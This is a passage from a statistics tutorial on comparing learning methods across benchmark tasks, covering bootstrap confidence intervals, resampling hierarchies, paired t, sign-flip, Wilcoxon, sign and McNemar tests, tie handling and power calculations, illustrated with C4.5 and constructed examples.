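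The bootstrap-t interval requires a standard error for every resample. The mean has a formula for that, but a median or an interquartile mean usually needs a second bootstrap inside each resample. With 10,000 resamples and 100 inner ones for each, the total is 1,010,000. The method can also fail when there are few tasks. In the ten-task example, the 11% of resamples that contain only +1s have a standard error of zero, so their t* is infinite and the lower end of the interval is minus infinity. This bound is useless as an estimate, though it does reflect the fact that ten tasks put no firm limit on how low the average could be.

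Hesterberg also gives a formula that adjusts the t interval for skew without resampling, and its result was close to the bootstrap-t interval in a large sample. The methods compare as follows on the C4.5 data.

| Method | Interval for the mean gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| t interval | 0.004 to 0.027 |
| Percentile | 0.006 to 0.026 |
| Expanded percentile | 0.005 to 0.028 |
| BCa | 0.007 to 0.028 |
| Skew-adjusted t | 0.006 to 0.030 |

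All five intervals exclude zero, so the choice of method doesn't affect whether tuning m appears to help on average. When the methods disagree about whether the interval includes zero, the evidence is too weak to base a conclusion on any one of them.

Some software offers a "basic" bootstrap interval, also called the reverse percentile interval, which reflects the percentile interval around the observed summary. For the ten tasks it would run from −3.4 to +3.0. It extends farther on the side opposite the long tail, and Hesterberg advises against using it at all.

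### Coverage on realistic data

Hesterberg's simulations use textbook distributions. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested the same kinds of interval on distributions taken from real results. They used 12 segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour, and 12 classification tasks, with 19 trained models for each task. For each model and task, they fitted a smooth curve to the observed results and treated it as the true distribution. They then drew 10,000 samples of a given size from it, computed an interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the true value.

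With ten images, the t interval for the average overlap between predicted and correct outlines covered the true value 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap intervals covered it 88% to 89% of the time. These figures are close to what the formula for narrowness predicts. The t interval's advantage shrank quickly as the number of images grew, and BCa was as reliable from about 50 images onwards.

Skew affected coverage here too. The percentile interval needed about 25 images to reach 92.5% coverage in the median case for the overlap score, but about 75 for a score that measures the distance between outlines. Distances have no upper limit, so a few very bad outlines give them a long tail. In a statistical model of the results, skew accounted for about 48% of the variation in how quickly coverage approached 95%.

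BCa did very well for means but failed badly for medians, where its coverage fell as the samples grew. The percentile interval was the most robust across all settings. It also suits the median fairly well, even though the resampled medians of a small sample take only a few values and represent the real distribution poorly. Hesterberg notes that the interval's endpoints usually fall on or next to the values an exact method would give. For the ten tasks, the exact interval for the median is 0 to +1, and the percentile interval is +0.5 to +1.

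André and colleagues studied the score of one model on a set of images. Paired differences between two learning methods can be more or less skewed than either method's scores, so their sample sizes don't carry over directly to a comparison across tasks. Their ranking of the interval methods probably does carry over, since it agrees with the theory. For a mean over fewer than about 30 tasks, the t interval or the expanded percentile interval is therefore a better default than the plain percentile interval. BCa is worth adding when the differences are clearly skewed. For a median, the percentile interval is the reasonable choice.

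da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *GRAPHNETZ*, made a similar choice for a different kind of repetition. Their software for benchmarking graph neural networks reports a t interval over ten random seeds by default and offers the bootstrap as an option.

### When B wins every task

Suppose B wins all ten tasks. Every resample then also contains ten wins, so the bootstrap interval for the win rate is 100% to 100%. The exact binomial interval has a lower end of 69%, because a method that wins 69% of all tasks would still win ten out of ten 2.5% of the time. Taking more resamples doesn't widen the bootstrap interval, because a resample can't contain a loss that isn't in the data.

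The resulting coverage can be very low. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated the share of relevant texts that a classifier finds. With a true share of 95% and ten relevant texts, the percentile interval contained the true share in only 38% of samples. This is partly because the classifier finds all ten texts in 60% of samples, and each of those samples gives an interval of 100% to 100%, which excludes the true share. With 20 texts, coverage was still only 66%.

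The Wald interval, the usual formula for a proportion, fails in the same way because its standard error is also zero at 0% and 100%. D'Oro and colleagues found that it covered the true success rate only 25% of the time when a model made three attempts at a scenario. In their data, most models either always succeeded or always failed for a given scenario and set-up.

Several intervals avoid the problem. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains the true win rate at least 95% of the time but is often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is somewhat narrower, and its coverage is usually close to 95%. For ten wins out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. D'Oro and colleagues use it for individual scenarios.

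Anglin proposes a correction to the bootstrap for measures that have no such formula. The analyst adds one invented success and one invented failure to the data, then resamples as usual. For ten wins in ten, the analyst resamples from 11 wins and one loss, which gives an interval from 75% to 100%. In Anglin's simulations, coverage was about 95% or higher at all the rates and sample sizes tested. The correction guards against false certainty, but it also pulls estimates towards 50%, so it shouldn't change the win rate that a paper reports.

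A simple win rate does not need a bootstrap, because its exact interval is easy to compute. With other summaries, the bootstrap also fails to account for tasks missing from the sample, but the problem is harder to notice. If the ten-task benchmark had happened to omit the task on which B collapses, the bootstrap interval for the mean difference would have been entirely above zero.

### Resampling runs, tasks or both

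When each task has several runs, the analyst must decide what to resample. Hesterberg's rule is to resample the same way the original data arose. In a comparison of methods, this means resampling whatever would change if someone repeated the study.

If a repeat of the experiment would use the same tasks, only the runs should vary between bootstrap samples. The stratified bootstrap does this by keeping every task and resampling its runs with replacement. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for reinforcement learning, where researchers compare agents on a fixed list of games.

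They tested it by drawing small sets of runs from 200 runs of one agent, and found that with three runs per game the intervals were too narrow. The cause is the same factor √((N − 1)/N), but N is now the number of runs within one task rather than the total number of scores. The standard error is 18% too small with three runs per game and 29% too small with two, however many games there are. With one run per task, the stratified bootstrap draws that run every time, so the interval has zero width. Hesterberg met the same problem in a British government department's survey that had only two people in each group.

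If the claim covers new tasks, the analyst has to resample tasks. One way is to draw whole tasks and keep all of each task's runs, which amounts to applying the basic procedure to the N task averages. Another is the hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples the runs within each drawn task.

The invented results from the section on designing the comparison, with ten tasks and five runs each, show how much depends on this choice.

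| What the bootstrap resamples | Standard error of the mean gain | Formula, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within fixed tasks | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Tasks, keeping their runs | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Tasks, then runs within them | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Resampling runs as well as tasks barely changes the interval here, because results vary much less between runs than between tasks. It also partly double-counts the variation between runs, which the task averages already include. This widens the interval, which happens to offset some of the narrowing caused by having only ten tasks. If runs varied a lot and tasks hardly at all, the double counting could nearly double the variance.

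Anglin's simulations fit this explanation. They use texts written by a sample of people, so people correspond to tasks and texts to runs. With 20 people and about 30 texts per person, resampling people and keeping each person's texts together gave 91.7% coverage, and resampling the texts as well gave 94.7%. (Both versions included the invented success and failure.) With only about three texts per person, keeping the texts together was enough, and resampling them as well made the interval too wide. At the degree of similarity Anglin assumed among one person's texts, resampling the texts widens the interval by about 11% with 30 texts per person, which roughly offsets the narrowness from having only 20 people. With three texts per person, it widens the interval by about 22%, which is more than necessary.

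Leaving out the higher level (people) is a far worse error than double counting the lower level (texts). With about 30 texts per person, an interval computed as if all texts were independent contained the true rate only about 65% of the time.

D'Oro and colleagues tested bootstrap intervals on data with three levels. In DigiWorld, each app has several scenarios, such as sending a payment. Each scenario comes in several configurations, which change things like the stored data or the colour theme, and the model makes several attempts, or rollouts, at each configuration. The researchers simulated a benchmark of 15 apps, with eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three rollouts per configuration, using amounts of variation estimated from real results. They then checked how often each kind of bootstrap interval contained the true average success rate.

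| What the bootstrap resamples | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Rollouts only | 17% |
| Rollouts and configurations | 56% |
| Rollouts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

With 9,720 rollouts in the simulated benchmark, sampling rollouts contributes a standard error of only about half a percentage point to the success rate. Sampling scenarios contributes about 2.3 points, because there were only 120 scenarios and success rates varied between them with a standard deviation of about 25 points. A bootstrap that resamples only rollouts leaves out this larger error. Success rates differed far less between configurations, by about 5 points.

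The simulation used 200 artificial experiments, so the 95% figure is uncertain by about 3 points either way. It also applies to a single model's score. To compare two models, the analyst would apply the same scheme to the differences, keeping both models' results together each time a scenario is drawn.

Even the full version keeps the 15 apps fixed, because D'Oro and colleagues regard them as a curated set, not a random sample. Their 95% coverage therefore holds for new scenarios in the same apps. Someone who wants to know which model would do better on apps outside the benchmark must resample the apps too. The number of tasks is then 15, and the interval needs the small-sample corrections.

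## Testing whether the difference could be chance

A comparison can include a significance test as well as an interval. The sign test uses only the direction of each difference. The paired t-test, the sign-flip permutation test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also use its size. These three weigh size differently and have different null hypotheses, so they can give different results for the same table.

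### The paired t-test

The t-test compares the mean difference with its standard error:

t = d̄ / (s/√N)

where d̄ is the mean of the N differences and s is their standard deviation. The null hypothesis is that the mean difference over the whole population of tasks is zero. It makes no claim about the median or the win rate. If the null hypothesis is true, the tasks are independent and the differences have a normal distribution, t follows Student's t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. This is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal curve when N is small.

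In the C4.5 data, t is 0.0155/0.00545, or 2.85. With 13 degrees of freedom that gives p = 0.014.

Urbano (2026) points out in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* that, in practice, the t-test only needs the mean of the differences to be close to normal. The mean of a large sample usually is, whatever the shape of the distribution of individual values. Urbano drew 100,000 samples of each size from a skewed distribution with a true mean of zero. At the 5% level, the t-test gave false positives in 8.4% of samples of five, 5.6% of samples of 50 and 5.2% of samples of 500.

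Comparisons of learning methods usually use few data sets. Demšar notes that with fewer than about 30, the t-test needs the differences between methods to be normally distributed, but tests of normality have too little power in such small samples to show whether the differences are normal.

A single very large gain can also weaken a t-test's evidence for B. Suppose again that B had reached a perfect AUC on lymphography, gaining 0.225 there instead of 0.063, with its other results unchanged. The mean gain would be larger, but the standard error would nearly triple, so p would rise from 0.014 to 0.11 and the result would no longer be significant.

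### The sign-flip permutation test

If A and B were interchangeable, the gain of 0.063 on lymphography could just as easily have been a loss of 0.063. The sign-flip test's null hypothesis is that this holds for every task, so the distribution of the differences is symmetric about zero. The test keeps the size of each difference, tries every combination of plus and minus signs, and counts how many give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

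Flipping the two zeros in the C4.5 data changes nothing, so only the 12 other differences matter, and they have 2¹² = 4,096 sign patterns. In thousandths of AUC, the real gains add up to 230 and the real losses to 13. A pattern favours B at least as strongly if its losses add up to 13 or less. Fifteen patterns do:

- one pattern with no losses
- six with a single loss of 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9
- eight with two losses, such as 5 and 8 or 6 and 7

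Fifteen mirror-image patterns favour A just as strongly, so the p-value is 30/4,096, or about 0.007. It would be the same if the gain on lymphography were 0.225, because the same 15 patterns would be counted.

The number of patterns doubles with each task and passes a billion at 30 tasks, so software switches to a random sample when there are many tasks. The library by Chandrahas tries every pattern for up to 12 differences and samples beyond that. With R sampled patterns, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1), so very small p-values need a large sample.

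### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon test, published in 1945, replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks. According to Urbano, the aim was to make the calculation easier before computers, not to protect against non-normal data. The null hypothesis, as in the sign-flip test, is that the differences are symmetric about zero.

The first step is to rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, from 1 for the smallest to N for the largest. Differences of equal size get the average of their ranks, so if +5 and −5 are in third and fourth place, both get 3.5. The next step is to add up the ranks of the gains and, separately, the ranks of the losses. Demšar splits the ranks of zero differences equally between the two sums.

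| Task | Difference, in thousandths | Rank | Added to gains | Added to losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lung cancer | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| mushroom | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| adult (sample) | +5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | |
| iris | −5 | 3.5 | | 3.5 |
| ionosphere | +6 | 5 | 5 | |
| liver disorders | +7 | 6 | 6 | |
| breast cancer | −8 | 7 | | 7 |
| voting | +9 | 8 | 8 | |
| breast cancer wisconsin | +17 | 9 | 9 | |
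| wine | +21 | 10 | 10 | |
| primary tumor | +22 | 11 | 11 | |
| cmc | +33 | 12 | 12 | |
| rheum | +47 | 13 | 13 | |
| lymphography | +63 | 14 | 14 | |
| Sum | | | 93 | 12 |

If the null hypothesis were true, both sums would be about 52.5, half the total of 105. The test statistic T is the smaller sum, here 12. For 14 tasks, a printed table of critical values calls the result significant at the 5% level if T is 21 or less. The usual formula converts T into a number of standard deviations:

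z = [T − N(N + 1)/4] / √[N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24]

This gives z = −40.5/15.9 = −2.54, and p = 0.011 from the normal curve. The exact p-value, 0.008, comes from trying every sign pattern, as in the sign-flip test, but summing ranks instead of differences.

The Wilcoxon test depends only on ranks, so a gain of 0.225 on lymphography would have the same effect as one of 0.063. Either gain would be the largest difference and get rank 14.

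The Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests, like the sign test, cannot reach the 5% level with five tasks. With six tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031.

### Three ways to treat zero differences

A difference of zero has no sign, so the Wilcoxon test needs a rule for it. Wilcoxon dropped the zeros and ranked the rest. In 1959 Pratt proposed ranking the zeros with the other differences, then leaving their ranks out of both sums. A third rule, used in the table above, splits the zeros' ranks between the two sums. The three rules give nearly the same answer for the C4.5 data.

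| Treatment of zeros | Ranks of gains | Ranks of losses | p, normal approximation | p, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 71.5 | 6.5 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Rank, then drop (Pratt) | 91.5 | 10.5 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Split | 93 | 12 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

The three ways of handling zeros give very different p-values when there are many zeros. Suppose the benchmark had 100 more tasks, all tied. With the normal approximation, dropping the zeros would still give p = 0.011. Pratt's rule would give 0.019, because the 12 remaining differences would have ranks from 103 to 114. With ranks so similar, a large difference counts little more than a small one, so the test resembles a sign test. Splitting the zeros and using the formula above would give 0.21, because the formula allows for variation that the zeros don't contribute, as in the sign test with split ties.

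A single zero can matter when many other differences share a rank. In the constructed example, B gains 1 point on eight tasks, ties on one and loses 20 points on the last. Dropping the zero gives the eight gains rank 4.5 each and the loss rank 9, and the exact p-value is 0.15. Under Pratt's rule, the zero takes rank 1, the gains get 5.5 each and the loss gets 10, and the exact p-value is 0.039. The p-values differ because of a coincidence in the rank sums. With the zero dropped, two losses of 1 point have the same rank sum as the one loss of 20 (4.5 + 4.5 = 9), so the 28 sign patterns with two such losses and no others are as extreme as the observed result and count toward the p-value. Under Pratt's rule, these patterns have a rank sum of 11, which is above the observed 10, so they don't count.

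Splitting the zero's rank also gives 0.039. But Demšar's version ignores one zero when the number of zeros is odd. Here that drops the only zero and gives 0.15.

Dropping zeros can also mean that a slightly worse result for B strengthens the evidence that B is better. If B had lost by a tenth of a point on the tied task, the exact p-value would have fallen from 0.15 to 0.094. Pratt devised the alternative rule to prevent this, and it is a reasonable choice when zeros are common. Researchers should choose a rule in advance and state which one they used.

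### Tied ranks and software defaults

When several differences share a rank, the rank sums vary less than the standard formula assumes. The corrected variance is

variance = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24 − sum of (g³ − g)/48

where n is the number of differences left after dropping zeros, and the sum runs over groups of g differences of equal size. In the C4.5 data only one pair shares a rank, and the correction reduces the variance from 162.5 to 162.4. In the ten-task example the eight gains form one group, and the variance falls from 71.25 to 60.75. That changes the approximate p-value from 0.11 to 0.083. Both are well below the exact value of 0.15, because the rank sums can take only a few values and the normal curve fits them badly.

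A program's default method therefore matters. SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, drops zeros unless the user chooses another rule. For up to 50 differences, it calculates an exact p-value if none are zero and no two are equal. If some are zero or equal, it tries all the sign patterns for up to 13 differences and uses the normal approximation for more. The 14 C4.5 tasks exceed that limit, so SciPy uses the approximation and gives p = 0.011. If an analyst removes the two zeros first, only 12 differences remain and SciPy gives p = 0.007.

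Computer arithmetic can also break ties. Subtracting 0.775 from 0.825, for example, leaves a tiny rounding error, so two differences that should both be 0.05 can get different ranks. In a SciPy documentation example with four pairs, this changes a one-sided p-value from 0.50 to 0.56. The documentation recommends subtracting first, rounding the differences just enough to restore the true ties, and passing those to the test. But Demšar warns that rounding to one or two decimals creates so many ties that the test loses power.

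### Why it is not a test of the median

The Wilcoxon test is a test of the median difference only if the distribution of the differences is symmetric. The median then equals the mean, so the test is equally a test of both. Many textbooks describe it as a test of whether the median difference is zero. Urbano found the median mentioned in 11 of 25 statistics textbooks, and also calls the procedure "formally a test for the *median*".

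Without symmetry, the Wilcoxon test can give a significant result when the median difference is zero. Suppose B loses on half of all tasks, by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1 point, and gains on the other half, by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 10 points. The median difference is zero, but most gains are larger than most losses and so get higher ranks. With enough tasks, the Wilcoxon test is almost certain to be significant, while the sign test would be significant only by chance.

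The rank test measures whether B tends to come out ahead when its differences on two randomly chosen tasks are averaged. Averaging the two differences for every pair of tasks, including each task paired with itself, gives N(N + 1)/2 values called Walsh averages. For the 14 C4.5 tasks, 91 of the 105 averages are positive, 10 are negative and 4 are zero. Splitting the zeros equally between the positive and negative counts gives 93 and 12, which are the two rank sums.

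The median of the Walsh averages is the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, which is the measure of size that matches the Wilcoxon test. It estimates the pseudomedian, the median of the average of two randomly drawn differences. As *A framework for paired-sample hypothesis testing for high-dimensional data* (2023) explains, this can differ from the ordinary median, but the two coincide when the distribution is symmetric. For the C4.5 data the estimate is 0.013, between the median of 0.008 and the mean of 0.0155. (Leaving out the two zeros would raise it to 0.015.)

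The Walsh averages also give a confidence interval. With 14 tasks the critical value is 21, so we discard the 21 smallest and 21 largest of the 105 averages. The remaining averages run from 0.003 to 0.0275, which is the 95% interval if the differences are symmetric about their centre.

The standard procedure is not exact without symmetry, even as a test of whether the pseudomedian is zero, because its p-values are still calculated by flipping the signs of the differences. *The robusTest package* (2022), which describes a set of statistical tests for R, makes this criticism and provides a corrected version whose false positive rate is right in large samples.

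The Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests remain exact for the hypothesis that A and B are interchangeable, since interchangeability implies that the differences are symmetric around zero. Skewness becomes a problem when someone rejects that hypothesis and concludes that one method is better on average. Some skewness was predictable in the C4.5 comparison because tuning could always select m = 0, the value A used. Tuning was therefore unlikely to do much harm but could help a lot.

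### Four answers for ten tasks

The ten-task example shows how far apart the tests can be.

| Test | Null hypothesis | p, C4.5 (14 tasks) | p, constructed (10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test, ties dropped | wins are as likely as losses | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Wilcoxon, exact, zeros dropped | differences symmetric about zero | 0.007 | 0.15 |
| Sign-flip test of the mean | differences symmetric about zero | 0.007 | 1.00 |
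| Paired t-test | mean difference is zero | 0.014 | 0.58 |

On the C4.5 data, all four p-values are below 0.05. On the ten tasks, the sign test is significant in favour of B and the t-test is not significant, while the mean of −1.2 points favours A.

The results differ because each test gives the 20-point loss a different weight. In the sign test, the loss counts the same as a 1-point gain, so B leads by eight to one. In the Wilcoxon test with the zero dropped, the loss has rank 9 and each gain has rank 4.5, so B leads by 36 to 9 in rank sums. In the t-test and the sign-flip test, the loss counts 20 times as much as each gain and outweighs all eight gains together.

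The p-value is 1.00 because every sign pattern gives a total at least as far from zero as the observed −12. Even when all eight 1-point differences have the opposite sign to the 20-point difference, the total is still 12 points from zero.

None of these results shows that the two methods perform equally well. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate for the ten tasks is +1, the same as the median, but its 95% interval runs from −9.5 to +1. The one huge loss and eight small gains also give strong reason to doubt that the differences are symmetric. The sign test doesn't assume symmetry, but it can only support the claim that B usually wins, not that B gains on average.

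The t-test, the Wilcoxon test and the sign test agree when the differences are perfectly balanced. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example with 20 data sets in which one algorithm leads by 30 points on ten and trails by 30 on the other ten. All three tests give p = 1.

### Demšar's experiment and its critics

Much of the Wilcoxon test's popularity in machine learning is due to Demšar, who gave three main reasons for preferring it to the t-test. It doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed, a few extreme results affect it less, and it assumes only that a larger difference on one task matters more than a smaller difference on another, not that a one-point difference matters equally on every task.

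Demšar also compared the tests in an experiment with seven learning algorithms, including three versions of C4.5 and two of naive Bayes. Ten-fold cross-validation gave the accuracy of each algorithm on 40 real data sets. To imitate researchers who each test a pair of algorithms on their own selection, the experiment drew ten of the 40 data sets at random, ran the tests, and repeated this 1,000 times. The draws could favour one algorithm. The probability of choosing data set i was proportional to

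1/(1 + e^(−k·dᵢ))

where dᵢ is the difference in accuracy on that data set. Setting k to 0 makes all data sets equally likely, and a larger k favours those on which the chosen algorithm does well.

In almost all comparisons, the Wilcoxon test gave lower p-values than the t-test and found significant differences more often. A t-test on relative differences was slightly weaker than one on absolute differences, and the sign test was much weaker than either. In theory, the t-test should have the most power when differences are normally distributed. Demšar therefore concluded that real differences between learning algorithms violate the t-test's assumptions, and recommended the Wilcoxon test unless there are many data sets or good reasons to expect normality.

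The experiment also measured whether repeated studies would agree, and its two measures gave conflicting results. The Wilcoxon test's p-values varied least from draw to draw, but the test looked the least reliable when measured by the probability that two studies reach the same conclusion at the 5% level. Demšar explains that its p-values were more often close to 0.05, where small changes reverse the conclusion. A useless test can score well on the second measure, since a test that never gives a significant result always leads to the same conclusion.

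A high rate of significant results is good only if the differences are real, which this experiment could not check. Demšar acknowledges this, arguing that there is no single correct answer because each test compares the algorithms in a different respect. The argument is sound, but it weakens the case for the Wilcoxon test, because some of that test's additional significant results may have come from skewed differences rather than a better average.

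Later authors have put more weight on this problem. Benavoli and colleagues say that the choice between the sign test and the Wilcoxon test should depend on whether symmetry is plausible. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial that Demšar co-wrote, states that the Wilcoxon test is miscalibrated when the differences are not symmetric. Strictly, an analyst would have to test for symmetry first, but failing to find asymmetry does not prove symmetry, and a preliminary test complicates the procedure. The tutorial follows common practice and skips this test, though it mainly recommends using Bayesian methods instead.

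Urbano makes the sharpest criticism and wants researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, to stop using the Wilcoxon test. In the simulation with skewed differences and a true mean of zero, the Wilcoxon test was significant in 11.7% of samples of 50, 62.9% of samples of 500 and all samples of 5,000. The t-test stayed close to 5% at all three sizes. The Wilcoxon test gets worse with more data here because larger samples make it better at detecting the skewness.

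Urbano also measured skewness, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution, in 53,703 real comparisons between search systems. Its absolute value was above about 0.5 in half of them and above about 1 in a quarter. The C4.5 differences have a skewness of about 1.1, though 14 values give only a rough estimate.

These figures count as false positives only if the question is about the mean, as it is for Urbano. Someone who wants extreme results to count for less may accept a different null hypothesis. The problem is also smaller with 14 tasks than with 500, and the t-test has its own problems in very small skewed samples. Still, the criticism refutes the common argument that the Wilcoxon test is the safe choice whenever data are not normal, because skewness is one of the most common departures from normality and the one this test handles worst.

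This problem affects the sign-flip test of the mean less. As the number of tasks grows, its p-values approach those of the t-test even when the differences are skewed. Earlier studies of search systems generally found that resampling tests had false positive rates close to the intended level, although Urbano notes that nobody has yet tested them against skewness as systematically.

### Similar counts, different p-values

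Two comparisons can have almost the same wins, ties and losses but very different p-values from a Wilcoxon test. *Soft Learning* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that trains 15 or 16 different learning algorithms on a data set and combines their predictions with weights chosen by cross-validation. The paper compares this method with nine others on 37 data sets. In a supplementary table, the method has 22 wins, 4 ties and 11 losses against CatBoost, a program that combines many decision trees (p = 0.064), and 22 wins, 3 ties and 12 losses against a neural network (p = 0.003).

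The second record is slightly worse, but its p-value is about 20 times smaller. This is possible in principle, because the Wilcoxon test accounts for the size of the differences. However, the table is unreliable. The scores in the main article give 29 wins, 2 ties and 6 losses against the neural network. The p-value of 0.064 is also one-sided in the article's methods section but two-sided in the supplement.

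Recalculating from the published scores gives a sounder example of the same effect, with zeros dropped and two-sided tests used throughout. A random forest is another method that combines decision trees.

| Soft Learning against | Wins/ties/losses | Sign test p | Wilcoxon p |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 22/4/11 | 0.080 | 0.15 |
| Random forest | 24/4/9 | 0.014 | 0.003 |

The recalculated p-value of 0.15 against CatBoost suggests that the published 0.064 is one-sided. Soft Learning's records against CatBoost and the random forest differ by only two wins and two losses, but the Wilcoxon p-values differ by a factor of more than 40. Five of the six largest differences from the random forest are gains for Soft Learning, while three of the six largest from CatBoost are losses, including one of 17 points on simulated satellite data. Aledhari and colleagues attribute that loss to memory limits,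 which forced them to leave CatBoost out of the combination on that data set.

The Wilcoxon p-values depend on ranking differences in two kinds of score together. On 25 of the data sets the score is accuracy, and on the other 12 it is R², the share of the variation in a numerical outcome that a model explains. A gain of 0.11 in R² gets a higher rank than a gain of 0.06 in accuracy, though there is no obvious reason it should. The sign test avoids this comparison.

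### Choosing a test before seeing the scores

The choice of test should follow from the claim that the researchers want to make.

| Claim | Estimate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| B raises the average, or the total, over many tasks | mean difference | paired t-test, or sign-flip test of the mean |
| B wins more often than it loses | win rate | sign test |
| B tends to gain, with large differences counting for more but not in proportion | Hodges–Lehmann estimate | Wilcoxon test, if symmetry is plausible |

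With fewer than about 30 tasks and strong skewness, neither test of the mean is fully reliable, and a result that is significant under only one of them is weak evidence. If the tasks' scores have no common scale, the sign test is the natural choice despite its low power.

Researchers can often judge whether the differences will be roughly symmetric before running any experiments. The differences are likely to be skewed if B can always revert to A's settings, or if A already scores close to perfect on many tasks. Symmetry is more plausible if A and B are unrelated algorithms of similar quality.

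Researchers have to choose the test before they see the scores, because running four tests gives four chances of a significant result. Someone who ran all four on the ten tasks could report only the sign test and conclude that B is significantly better, or report only the t-test and conclude that there is no significant difference. Each p-value would be correct for its own null hypothesis, but readers of either report would not know that the conclusion depended on the choice of test. Running several tests is fine if the report identifies the one chosen in advance and includes the results of the others.

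### McNemar's test for items within one task

All these tests compare methods across tasks. McNemar's test, from 1947, is the standard choice for comparing two classifiers on the items of a single task, where each answer is either right or wrong. It uses only the items that exactly one classifier gets right. The null hypothesis is that, on these items, each classifier is equally likely to be the one that is right.

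Suppose a task has 500 items, B alone is right on 30 of them and A alone on 20. B is then 2 points more accurate. The test compares 30 with 20 as a sign test compares wins with losses, and p is 0.20. The library by Chandrahas uses the exact binomial calculation when fewer than 25 items separate the classifiers and an approximation for larger numbers:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of items that only B and only A get right. Here χ² is 81/50, or 1.62, which also gives p = 0.20.

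A significant result would mean that B is probably better on further items from the same task, but it would not show whether B is better on other tasks, no matter how many items the test included.

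## Judging small and non-significant differences

A high p-value does not show that two methods perform equally well. In the constructed example of ten tasks, the paired t-test gives p = 0.58, but the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from −5.9 to +3.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a large loss to a useful gain.

Conversely, a low p-value can make a small difference look important. *Time for a change* compares J48, a version of C4.5, with a variant that grafts extra branches onto the finished tree. Over 54 data sets, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.000 to three decimals. The grafted tree is ahead on most data sets, but usually by less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. The p-value is low because these small differences nearly all favor the grafted tree, but that consistency is no reason for a user to switch.

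Large benchmarks also leave some comparisons undecided. *FlavourBench* (2026), which scores language models on 534 cooking tasks, marks the pairs of models that its tests cannot separate and warns that such a result does not show the two models are equal.

### How many tasks a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. For the sign test, let q be the true share of untied tasks that B wins. The number of untied tasks needed is about

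N = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If B wins 60% of all tasks, N is (0.98 + 0.41)²/0.1², or about 194. If B wins 75%, N is about 29. The exact test usually needs a few more tasks, because its false positive rate is usually below 5%.

For the t-test, let D be the true mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Then

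N = (1.96 + 0.84)²/D² + 2

The 2 in the formula allows for estimating the standard deviation. A standardised difference of 0.2 needs about 200 tasks and one of 0.5 needs about 34. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as substitutes for survey respondents, reports that a paired t-test can detect a D of 0.280 with 100 pairs and 0.342 with 67. Without the 2, the formula gives the same values.

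The calculation also works backwards, from the number of tasks to the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Tasks | Where this size occurs | Smallest D, t-test | Smallest win rate, sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | credit risk, size of losses | 1.3 | 97% |
| 14 | credit risk, defaults; C4.5 example | 0.81 | 89% |
| 23 | median since 2021 in learning from rare classes | 0.61 | 79% |
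| 37 | Soft Learning | 0.47 | 72% |
| 54 | J48 and its grafted variant | 0.39 | 69% |
| 108 | time-series archive | 0.27 | 64% |
| 534 | FlavourBench | 0.12 | 56% |

The first two sizes come from *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), which compares 33 methods for predicting defaults and 27 for predicting the size of the loss. With seven data sets, a sign test is significant only if one method wins on all seven. On most benchmarks in the table, tests can reliably detect only large or very consistent differences. In the C4.5 data the observed D is 0.76, so the effect of tuning m was significant partly because it was unusually consistent. A test on 14 tasks as variable as those in the C4.5 data has an 80% chance of detecting a mean AUC gain of 0.0165.

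*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises researchers to calculate power for the smallest difference that would change their decision, rather than the difference they hope to report. It cites a 2020 analysis by Card and colleagues, who found that many test sets in GLUE, a collection of language tasks, were too small to detect the improvements that papers claimed on them.

A power calculation must count tasks rather than repeated runs of the same task. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) studies how review comments help language models edit R programs. Its pilot found a mean gain of 0.119 in score with a standard deviation of 0.309, from which the researchers calculated that they needed 55 pairs of results per model. They had 36 tasks, so they planned to run each one twice to get 72 pairs. They later acknowledged that the power depended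 on the number of tasks, and no calculation had justified that number.

Repeated runs are the right unit of analysis when the question concerns a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to compare two coding agents on the same 500 software problems. Their median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a true gap of 2 points takes about 10 runs per agent, and detecting a gap of 1 point takes about 37.

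### Differences too small to matter

To conclude that two methods perform equally well for practical purposes, an analyst first has to declare a range of differences that are too small to matter, called the region of practical equivalence. For accuracy, *Time for a change* uses −1 to +1 percentage point.

An analyst can use the region in two ways. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every mean difference outside it. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst assumes before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior. The posterior gives the probabilities that the difference lies below, inside and above the region.

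### An equivalence test on the 14 tasks

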